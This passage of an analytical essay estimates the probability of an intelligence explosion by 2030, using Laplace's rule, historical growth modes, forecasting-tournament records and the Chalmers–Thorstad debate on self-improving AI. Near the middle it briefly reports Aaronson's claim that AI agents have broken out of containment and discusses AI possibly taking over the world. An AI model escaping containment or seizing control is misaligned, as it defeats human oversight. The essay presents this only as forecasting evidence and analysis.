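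Ord illustrates this with a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If something has failed to happen in *n* periods, and you know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a decisive event about 1 chance in 2,000 in the next century. Ord then measures history in lifetimes instead of years. By his figures, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as roughly a twentieth of history, and the prior rises to 5 percent. A variant of the rule that he prefers gives 2.5 percent.

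MacAskill felt that Ord was producing an answer from nothing. If the first human had used Laplace's rule, she would have given herself a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew billions would follow. If she knew there would be exactly three people, their chances under the rule would add up to only 75 percent, although one of them has to be the strongest. The answer also changes if you start counting from the first mammals or the first factories.

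Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength when the population is known, only for cases such as events that can't happen twice. He also objected that MacAskill's method implies almost no chance of extinction in the next century, even after looking at the evidence. But he admitted a weakness in his own prior. Laplace's rule gave humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event. MacAskill suggested that this long stretch without one should move people towards priors on which such events are very rare.

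One commenter in the same discussion distinguished "firsts" from "mosts". We should use a different prior for the first year in which anybody was called Steve than for the year with the most Steves. An intelligence explosion is a first, so Ord's way of counting suits it better than MacAskill's. But Ord's 5 percent is for a whole century and includes every kind of decisive event, such as a war that kills everyone. Spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.2 percent for the next four years.

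### Mogensen and the two averages

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen, who worked at the same Oxford institute as MacAskill, raises a different problem with MacAskill's claim. It assumes that humanity will survive long enough to spread among the stars, whereas Parfit had in mind a time when survival is in doubt. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, Mogensen points out, there would be no urgency about preventing extinction this century, because we would know that it wasn't going to happen. He suggests saying only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which changes the prior drastically.

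Suppose that history is equally likely to last 100 centuries or 10 million centuries in all. Its expected length is about 5 million centuries, and one divided by that is about 2 in 10 million. This looks like the prior probability that ours is the most influential century, but it isn't. If history lasts 100 centuries, the probability is 1 in 100. If it lasts 10 million, the probability is 1 in 10 million. Since the two lengths are equally likely, the prior is the average of those two probabilities:

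½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1/10,000,000 ≈ 1/200

This is 25,000 times as large. If *N* is the number of centuries, the prior is the expected value of 1/*N*, written E(1/*N*), not 1/E(*N*). With Mogensen's figures, a 10 percent chance that the present generation is the last makes the prior at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

In March 2020, MacAskill added a correction to his 2019 post, which had suggested the mistaken calculation. He explained that he meant the probability that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. In the example, that probability is ½ × 1/10,000,000, or 1 in 20 million. So he can keep a tiny prior, but only for a claim that includes a very long future.

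The listener can't learn much about machines from either number. Nearly all of the 1 in 200 comes from the possibility that history is short, in which case this century has a good chance of being the most influential because there are few others. A short history could pass without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion could happen by 2030 even if history isn't long.

MacAskill also argues that people have become more influential as their knowledge has grown, and that this should continue, so the most influential people are probably still to come. Mogensen points out that this implies we are more influential than anyone before us. At least 100 billion people have lived, so by MacAskill's own method the prior for being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill bases his belief that our time is more influential than all earlier ones on ordinary historical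 evidence about what people in 1600 knew and could do. That is a good reason, and it shows that informal evidence can sometimes overcome a very low prior.

### Every future is strange, but not every date

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky grants that his forecasts place us at a suspiciously special time, but argues that no alternative looks ordinary. He argues that AI could this century give rise to a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. A more conservative person might expect this to take 100,000 years, but on a chart of the galaxy's whole history the two views are less than a pixel apart, and both put us at the very beginning. To be sure that it will never happen, a sceptic would need great confidence that technology can't achieve it, that future people will choose not to do it, or that humanity will go extinct first. Karnofsky gives these possibilities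 together more than an even chance, but he can't see how anyone could be nearly certain of them.

Karnofsky makes a similar argument about economic growth in *This Can't Go On*. If the world economy grows by 2 percent a year, it doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. Some readers objected that people might keep improving their lives without using more material, which he disputes in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He thinks that even if they could, society would have to change far more radically than it ever has. He expects growth to eventually stagnate, explode or collapse.

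This is a good answer to someone who assumes the world will always change at about its present pace, but it doesn't supply a date. Karnofsky admits that the conservative view lacks "the same urgency for our generation". In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he sums up a common reaction to his arithmetic as "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" That is a fair reply to a forecast for 2030, because if steady growth must end within 8,200 years and each year is equally likely, the chance that it ends in the next four is about 1 in 2,000.

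Growth might also end in stagnation. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* applies the same kind of arithmetic to energy and concludes that physical growth will stop within a century or two. If energy use kept growing at its historical pace, waste heat would make the earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years.

Karnofsky argues that if growth like today's can last at most another 82 centuries, ours is probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. The chance that it is the fastest of all is then about 1 in 80, far higher than one in millions. MacAskill agrees that rapid growth is the strongest reason to think our time unusually influential. He objects that it gives no reason to think this century more influential than others in the next few thousand years, let alone to single out the next four years. Karnofsky's own prior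 that a given century is the one that launches a galactic civilisation is about 1 in 1,000. He put the chance for this century at 15 to 30 percent, and accepted that evidence about AI had to justify the difference.

### Which past cases to count

The listener could instead ignore the galaxy and ask how similar forecasts have turned out. Predictions that the world is about to end or be transformed have a terrible record. For example, followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. If she counts 200 such predictions and all of them failed, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one about a half-percent chance of coming true.

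Miller worked from scripture, though, whereas people who forecast an intelligence explosion mostly work from trends in computing. Their predictions are still similar enough to his to justify some caution, because people may be drawn to predictions of this kind whatever the evidence. Karnofsky considers a broader class, everyone who has ever said that their cause has gigantic stakes. He says most of them must be wrong, so one has to ask whether this cause has better arguments or more trustworthy supporters. To answer that, the listener has to return to the argument she was hoping to avoid.

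Past forecasts of human-level AI are a closer match. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy review, which found that excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that few experts afterwards expected human-level AI in the medium term. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. He concludes that there was one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, rather than the long series of false alarms people often describe. If so, the record is too short to count heavily against a new forecast.

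**Steady growth** is a stronger reason to doubt an imminent explosion. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for about 150 years, while people adopted electricity, cars and computers. The economist Robin Hanson observed in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that no single technology visibly accelerated world growth between 1950 and 2003. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, Laplace's rule gives it a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) in the next *m* years. With 150 years of steady growth, the chance that growth explodes in the next four is 4/155, or about 2.6 percent. The rule gives the same chance of Martians landing, which also hasn't happened in 150 years, so the figure is only as good as the reason for taking the event seriously in the first place. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that the steadiness of growth made him especially sceptical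 of transformative AI by 2036. However, an explosion could begin inside AI companies some time before economic statistics showed it.

**Hanson's growth modes** make a sudden speed-up look much less strange. For *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output since two million BC. For most of that time people lived near subsistence, so output roughly tracked population. He found long periods of steady exponential growth separated by two abrupt changes. His 2008 essay gives these rounded figures:

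| Era | Time for the economy to double | Doublings in the era | Speed-up on the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60 times |

Each change took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. If another change brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson puts the doubling time at a week to a month, which fits an alternative estimate in his 1998 paper, where the doubling time of industrial growth approaches 6.3 years.

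The modes are a weaker guide to when the next change will come. The industrial era has already had more doublings than either era before it, so another change looks overdue. Hanson also compares the industrial era with the earlier growth of animal brains, which doubled in size 16 times, and gets a date of about 2075. One model in his 1998 paper gave dates from 1963 to 2162, depending on which era he used for comparison. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the change "within a century or so".

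The two changes can also serve as a crude prior for the next four years. If we count years, two changes in two million years is one per million years, or 4 chances in a million over four years. If we count doublings, two changes in 26 doublings is one per 13, and four years is about a quarter of a doubling, so the chance is about 2 percent. The second estimate is about 5,000 times the first. Doublings seem the better choice, because a bigger economy has more people and resources to discover a new way of growing. Hanson suggests a model of this kind.

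None of this is specifically about machines that improve themselves. Hanson expected engineers to copy human brains into computers, and thought these cheap workers would speed up growth enormously even if they never became cleverer than people. He found the idea of a self-improving machine interesting but thought one was unlikely any time soon.

The data are also poor. Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. A researcher who had built a statistical model of long-run growth remarked in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that fancy mathematics might give no more insight than verbal debate when the data are this bad.

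Recent growth doesn't fit a pattern of continual acceleration either. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years and the one that ended in 1975 took 15, but the next took 20 and the one after that has taken longer still. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that the last half-century lagged far behind the long-run trend. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though nobody can be sure this one will.

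Yudkowsky objects that the choice of past cases determines the answer. He and Hanson argued about this in 2008, in posts that make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s, and used such tools to develop better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson asked why a small group of AI minds should do any better.

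Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's historic innovations, which ran from animal brains to industry, were "the wrong list" because farming set too low a standard. He asked what distinguished Engelbart's tools from the two cases in which he thought something really had taken over the world, neither of which was farming or industry. AI will probably disappoint if it is like Engelbart's tools, but it may change everything if it is like the first human brains. The listener can't learn from history which comparison is right, so she still has to take the inside view and look at how AI works.

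Yudkowsky is right that no single reference class is enough to answer the question. But he picked his own cases because they succeeded spectacularly, and a list of successes can't show how often such things fail. The listener does better to try several classes and see how much her answer changes.

### Davidson's estimates from sparse information

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a prior for AI itself while deliberately ignoring almost everything known about it. Karnofsky describes the exercise. Imagine that you went into isolation in 1956, when people started trying to build AI. Every year you learn how long they have been trying, how many researchers and how much computing power they have used, and whether they have succeeded yet. Success means artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. These are the probabilities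 Davidson thought you should give in 2021:

| AGI by | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8 percent | 1 to 18 percent |
| 2060 | 13 percent | 3 to 25 percent |
| 2100 | 20 percent | 5 to 35 percent |

Because the attempt is so young, the numbers aren't tiny. Another fifteen years would add little to thousands of years of failure, but it adds a lot to 65. Laplace's rule on its own would give 15/81, or 19 percent, by 2036, and Davidson's best guess is less than half of that. The starting date matters less than one might expect, because even if people have in some sense been trying since civilisation began, the coming decades will still contain a large share of all the research and computing ever put into the attempt.

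An 8 percent chance of AGI over fifteen years, spread evenly, comes to about 2 percent for any four years. To get her prior for an intelligence explosion by 2030, the listener has to multiply that by the chance that one would promptly follow AGI. Her prior is about 1 percent if she thinks an explosion would follow half the time, and 0.1 percent if she thinks it would follow one time in twenty.

Several of these methods give a probability of between 0.1 and 3 percent for an explosion in the next four years. They aren't independent evidence, because most of them rely on Laplace's rule or something close to it, and would share its mistakes. But a sceptic who starts from one in a million can't justify that figure just by saying that nothing like this has happened before. She needs a further reason, such as evidence that machines can't do research or that research can't speed up enough.

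## How often judgements of absurdity about technology have been right

A sceptic might give the apparent absurdity of an intelligence explosion as a further reason to doubt it. If things that struck people as absurd have hardly ever happened, that absurdity counts heavily against an explosion, even if she can't say what would stop one. But in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky judged the record of such predictions so bad that people who called things absurd would have done better to say "I don't know".

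His example is the 1913 fraud case over de Forest's forecast of transatlantic speech, which engineers achieved two years later, from Virginia to Paris. One commenter objected that such cases are a "highly self-selected sample". People retell de Forest's story because he was right and have forgotten most of the promoters whose absurd machines never worked. Another commenter quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

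The first commenter expected the heuristic to do better on all the predictions people made in 1900, and remembered a list from that year, perhaps half of which had come true. The list doesn't support the objection much, because nobody recorded which predictions sounded absurd at the time. A fair test would take claims that people called absurd before anyone knew the outcome and count how many came true. No such collection seems to exist, but we can calculate what the count would have to be for Yudkowsky to be right.

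### What a wrong "absurd" costs

Forecasters often use a logarithmic score, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and everyone else scores less. A forecaster who gives a claim a 1 percent chance loses only 0.01 if it turns out false, because she gave 99 percent to the actual outcome, but loses 4.61 if it turns out true.

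Suppose a person calls ten claims absurd. The table shows her total score for several probabilities she might have in mind. A probability of 50 percent means "I don't know".

| Probability given to each claim | None comes true | One comes true | Two come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | −0.01 | −6.92 | −13.82 |
| 1 percent | −0.10 | −4.70 | −9.29 |
| 10 percent | −1.05 | −3.25 | −5.45 |
| 50 percent | −6.93 | −6.93 | −6.93 |

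If one of the ten comes true, she again does worse at 1 percent than at 10, but much better than someone who answers 50 percent to everything. Let *p* be the share of such claims that come true. A verdict of 1 percent and a verdict of 50 percent score equally well when

*p* ln 0.01 + (1 − *p*) ln 0.99 = ln 0.5

which makes *p* about 15 percent. So if "absurd" means 1 percent, Yudkowsky is right only if more than about 15 percent of the things people call absurd come true. If it means one in a thousand, the threshold is 10 percent, and for one in a million it is 5. Even 5 percent seems far too high for everything that people have ever dismissed, which includes a great many ghosts and perpetual motion machines. It is much more believable for what well-informed people predicted about technology fifty years ahead.

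But 50 percent is a very low standard, because nobody expects half of a thousand strange predictions to come true. A better comparison is with someone who gives each prediction a 10 percent chance. Someone who says 1 percent each time is more accurate than that only if fewer than about 4 percent of the predictions come true. So the commenter could be right that calling such predictions absurd is more accurate than saying "I don't know", and the people who do it could still be far too confident.

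### Old forecasts, scored

Some people have checked large numbers of old predictions, though none of them aimed to test judgements of absurdity. For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Karnofsky worked with Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, which scored predictions from the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose these writers because he wanted people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, had probably thought about it with some care, and were clearly not famous just for having been right. He concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

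The scores depend a good deal on how the scorer reads a prediction. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". A reader of Karnofsky's post noticed that this prediction was marked incorrect, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in 1961. The prediction was correct if a single cosmonaut's flight counts as space travel, but not if Heinlein meant travel by ordinary passengers.

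The programmer Dan Luu reached the opposite verdict using a different sample, taken from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he judges their record quite bad overall and thinks this should make people doubt present-day long-range forecasts. The choice of people may explain part of the disagreement, since someone can become a well-known futurist by making striking predictions, accurate or not, while Asimov would be famous even if he had never made a forecast.

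Both studies assess the people who made predictions, not the people who dismissed them, and a futurist's bad record doesn't mean that those who dismissed him did well. If one in five of his predictions comes true, nobody should rely on him, but someone who gave each prediction a 1 percent chance would do worse on a logarithmic scoring rule than someone who gave each a 50 percent chance.

*Futurism's Track Record* draws on many old predictions and histories of invention to suggest that educated opinion has almost always massively underestimated what technology would be able to do. Futurists did far better on that, as long as they didn't violate known physics, but they were often too optimistic about dates and were as bad as everyone else at foreseeing the long-term effects on society. The author calls these claims impressions and would like to see a systematic survey. If they are right, the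 feeling that an intelligence explosion is absurd is poor evidence that it will never happen, but there is still reason to doubt the enthusiasts' dates.

### Missed dates in AI

Some dated forecasts in the history of AI deserved to be judged absurd. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In the same year, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by 2000. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses that line as an epigraph. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, when chatbots still made mistakes in multiplication. A listener who found all three forecasts absurd and gave each a 1 percent chance would have a total loss of 0.03,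 close to the perfect score of 0.

Sceptics have made the opposite mistake, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described his own in detail. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson didn't think the idea was too silly to answer, and he considered it compatible with all known laws of physics. But if forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", with obvious potential for surprises along the way.

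He gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about it. The most important came from his own field, where researchers can often state a problem clearly and still have no idea how to solve it. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but for centuries even the best of them couldn't say how far away the proof was. He had also tried AI himself at twelve, when he set out to write a program that would pass for human in conversation. He made a very nice interface but couldn't write the part that was supposed to understand the question. Another of his reasons was that other people were already thinking about the subject, which has nothing to do with when AI will arrive.

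Aaronson's main reason doesn't support his guess, because if nobody can tell how far away a proof is, it could be near. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments, accusing Aaronson of confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was a long way off. Yudkowsky wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible when they were a century off, and still looked that way when they were five years off. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of a few goals that people had reached by centuries of steady progress and essentially none that had taken millennia. Vassar's list is another selected sample, because it can't include goals that people have pursued for millennia and still not reached, but it does show how little evidence Aaronson had.

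In *Aaronson on Singularity*, Hanson agreed that hand-coded AI seemed far off, though he expected computer copies of human brains within half a century or so. He also thought that study could reduce the ignorance Aaronson described, but that almost no good academics did this work because most academics considered the subject "much too silly". If he was right, sceptics in those years couldn't treat the lack of serious research as a sign that there was nothing to find, because the subject's apparent absurdity had helped to cause that lack.

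### What Aaronson says now

Aaronson said again in a 2009 podcast that AI might take thousands of years. In 2023, after some of Yudkowsky's supporters mocked the podcast, he admitted the error in *On being wrong about AI*. In his defence, he pointed out that almost nobody had predicted how much neural networks would improve as companies made them bigger. Yudkowsky hadn't either, and seemed to have expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI. Aaronson still knew of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened.

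He regretted how he had handled his uncertainty. When he said that human-level AI might take thousands of years for all he knew, he thought he was being radically uncertain, but in practice he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change. He concluded that ignorance is never an excuse to default to guessing that "everything will stay basically the same". Häggström made the same complaint about his colleagues in Gothenburg, but it is more persuasive coming from someone who had made the mistake himself.

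Aaronson also recalls thinking in 2014 that someone could build a vastly better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't already trying this, and assumed they had a good reason he didn't know. That assumption was sensible, but companies later built their chatbots in much that way.

Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was among those who replied to him. Norvig found some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic and thought they were based on little more than extended curves. But many of Kurzweil's earlier predictions had come true, more than Norvig's own had, so Norvig trusted Kurzweil's predictions more than his own. He hadn't managed to resolve the conflict between Kurzweil's better record and how absurd the forecasts still sounded to him.

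By September 2026 Aaronson had given up his scepticism entirely. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier he and his colleagues thought it wildly implausible that a self-improving AI would take over the world without warning. They expected to see signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or solving famous open problems in mathematics, and thought that would be the time to panic. He thinks both have now happened. He asks whether he would have taken the news of recent weeks for the beginning of a singularity if someone had sent it back to 2006, and answers "yes, absolutely". He writes that Yudkowsky was right about what the greatest challenge of our lifetimes would be, "and you and I were wrong about it".

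Judging the news by the standard he would have used beforehand helps guard against finding a new excuse each time. It would work better if he had written the standard down in 2006, since people easily misremember what would once have convinced them. The signs he lists show that AI is far more capable than he expected, but not that AI systems are now speeding up their own improvement, so he could still be wrong to say that "the Singularity has already started".

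### Superforecasters and the Olympiad

Aaronson is only one person, and he attracts attention partly because he was so wrong. A forecasting tournament avoids this problem because the organisers record everyone's probabilities before the outcomes are known. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, its tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts in fields that bear on threats to humanity and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The participants explained their judgements to one another for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, above all about AI, and that neither group changed the other's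 views much.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the 169 participants did on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Four of these questions were about AI's performance on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and on three standard benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

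| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |

In July 2025, a Google model reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad. Dawn reported that it had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points out of 42, and that the Olympiad's president had confirmed the score as gold. About a tenth of the human contestants won gold that year, and five of them had full marks. Models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100 percent on the 2026 problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

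On the logarithmic score, the superforecasters lose 3.77 for the Olympiad alone. For all four outcomes they lose 10.4, against 6.2 for the experts. They were careful people with good records, and they gave reasons rather than just calling the outcomes absurd. But they were badly wrong about the Olympiad, to which they gave a probability about as low as the listener's 2 percent for an explosion.

The sceptics look better on the other questions. Over the 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that always predicted no change, which is close to a mechanical version of the nonabsurdity heuristic. The algorithm did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. The participants also expected too much of green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the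 air in 2024 was 32 times the true figure, and the experts' was 60 times.

It was a poor rule for AI, though. A second algorithm, which extended the current trend, did better on the whole. The organisers improved accuracy a great deal by taking the median of everyone's forecasts, but the median still didn't beat that algorithm. A sceptic who wants a rule of thumb instead of studying the arguments should probably use the second algorithm. For AI, it predicts continued fast progress, whereas an explosion would mean progress even faster than the trend.

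In two other exercises, forecasters expected too little of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The results fell in "the far right tail" of what they had thought possible. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, who gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. An OpenAI model solved one within about a year. A superforecaster whom the organisers interviewed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* said the question hadn't felt harder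 than the others, but that only people's accuracy would show whether it was.

Even forecasts for the same year can be too low. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. The figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a new Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

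### Forecasts that held up

Forecasters don't always underestimate progress, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for that year with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best result was 40.7 percent. The forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research engineering. They underestimated results by about 13 percentage points on simple computer tasks and by 20 on Cybench, a test of hacking. The forecasters knew the latest results and looked only one year ahead, which is much easier than forecasting 2025 from 2022.

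Sceptics can also point to good short-term records. Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions about 2025 as correct, including that AI agents would not become reliable that year. He chose and marked the predictions himself, so the score is probably flattering, but predictions that something won't happen within a year are usually right. Enthusiasts changed their minds during the same year. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many people brought their dates forward when models that reason step by step appeared, then pushed them back as 2025 went on. Even *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, has a superhuman programmer arriving a year and a half earlier than its writers expected.

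People can learn to estimate low probabilities well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowd had predicted, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A crowd's estimate of 2 percent is therefore generally worth taking seriously, though it may need correcting when the subject is AI.

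### From a medal to an explosion

Forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold, and it did, but that does not show that their low figures for an intelligence explosion are wrong too. A gold medal shows a level of ability on problems with checkable answers. An explosion depends on how much each gain in ability speeds up the next one, and AI could win every mathematics contest while its progress slows down.

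The listener also can't tell from the size of the surprise how much the medal favours an explosion, because that depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose she thinks gold by 2025 was 80 percent likely if an explosion is coming by 2030 and 20 percent likely if it isn't. The ratio is 4, which raises her probability of an explosion from 2 percent to about 7.5 percent. It would rise less if she thought AI could easily have reached gold through ordinary progress.

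If in 2022 she gave a medal in 2025 and an explosion by 2030 a 2 percent chance each because both seemed far-fetched, she now knows that her sense of the far-fetched was badly wrong for at least one kind of AI progress. She should give that sense less weight, but an explosion is a far bigger step than a medal, so the correction may not fully apply to it. The three benchmarks shouldn't count as three more separate lessons, because most of the errors in the table have the same explanation, which is that language models improved faster than people expected.

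The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was correlated with their beliefs about long-run risks, including those from AI, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Superforecasters and experts had almost the same accuracy overall, so accuracy doesn't favour one group's beliefs over the other's either.

A closer test is due in 2030. The tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent. If he does, the superforecasters will lose 4.61 on the logarithmic score and the experts 2.41. That result would still not show how much AGI speeds up AI research.

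## The direct argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

The direct argument reasons from premises about AI and research to the conclusion that an explosion will happen. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the best-known philosophical version. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the cleverest human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

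1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each premise applies only if no "defeater" intervenes. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thinks an explosion is most likely to fail because somebody chooses not to cause it. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government wouldn't try to stop such research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

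The argument does not imply that an intelligence explosion is imminent, because by "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, although he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. All three premises could be true even if no explosion came until the twenty-third century, so anyone who expects one by 2030 needs versions of them with much shorter timescales.

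### From human-level machines to cleverer ones

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as a person. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

Some philosophers have objected that the brain doesn't work like an ordinary computer. Chalmers replies that an artificial system needn't work like one either. If thinking depends on some unusual physical process, engineers could build a machine that uses it. Others have objected that a simulated brain might not understand anything. Chalmers answers by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood what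 it was doing. These are real objections to the premise, but Thorstad doesn't rely on them and grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at conceiving them doesn't make the children more intelligent. Engineers, however, can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm soon after they get it working. A critic could reject the premise by arguing that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to build minds stops at exactly our own level. Chalmers thinks both are unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had just happened to reach the upper limit.

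### Whether each gain leads to another as large

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and the 49th generation of machines is over a hundred times as intelligent as people. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then to 2.5, intelligence never rises by more than about 21 percent in total. Chalmers describes this case himself, and thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle to machines that keep amplifying their own abilities.

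Chalmers has little evidence that the returns won't diminish. He points out that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies are good. They show that Chalmers hasn't supported the premise, though it could still be true.

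Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting that intelligence could grow as fast as the singularity hypothesis requires. The first is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He uses "extraordinary" to mean that a claim has a low prior probability, so this reason is a more careful version of the listener's original reaction and not an objection to any premise. She can use it to decide how much evidence to ask for. But if she started from a prior of 1 percent because an explosion would be unprecedented, she can't lower her estimate again because the claim is extraordinary.

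His other four reasons do count against the third premise. Good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, resources and physical laws set limits, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

### Bostrom's effort and resistance

Nick Bostrom's 2014 version of the argument, which Thorstad sets out and criticises, replaces the proportionality thesis with a fraction:

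rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If a machine does its own design work, its effort grows with its intelligence. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead halves each time intelligence doubles, growth is hyperbolic.

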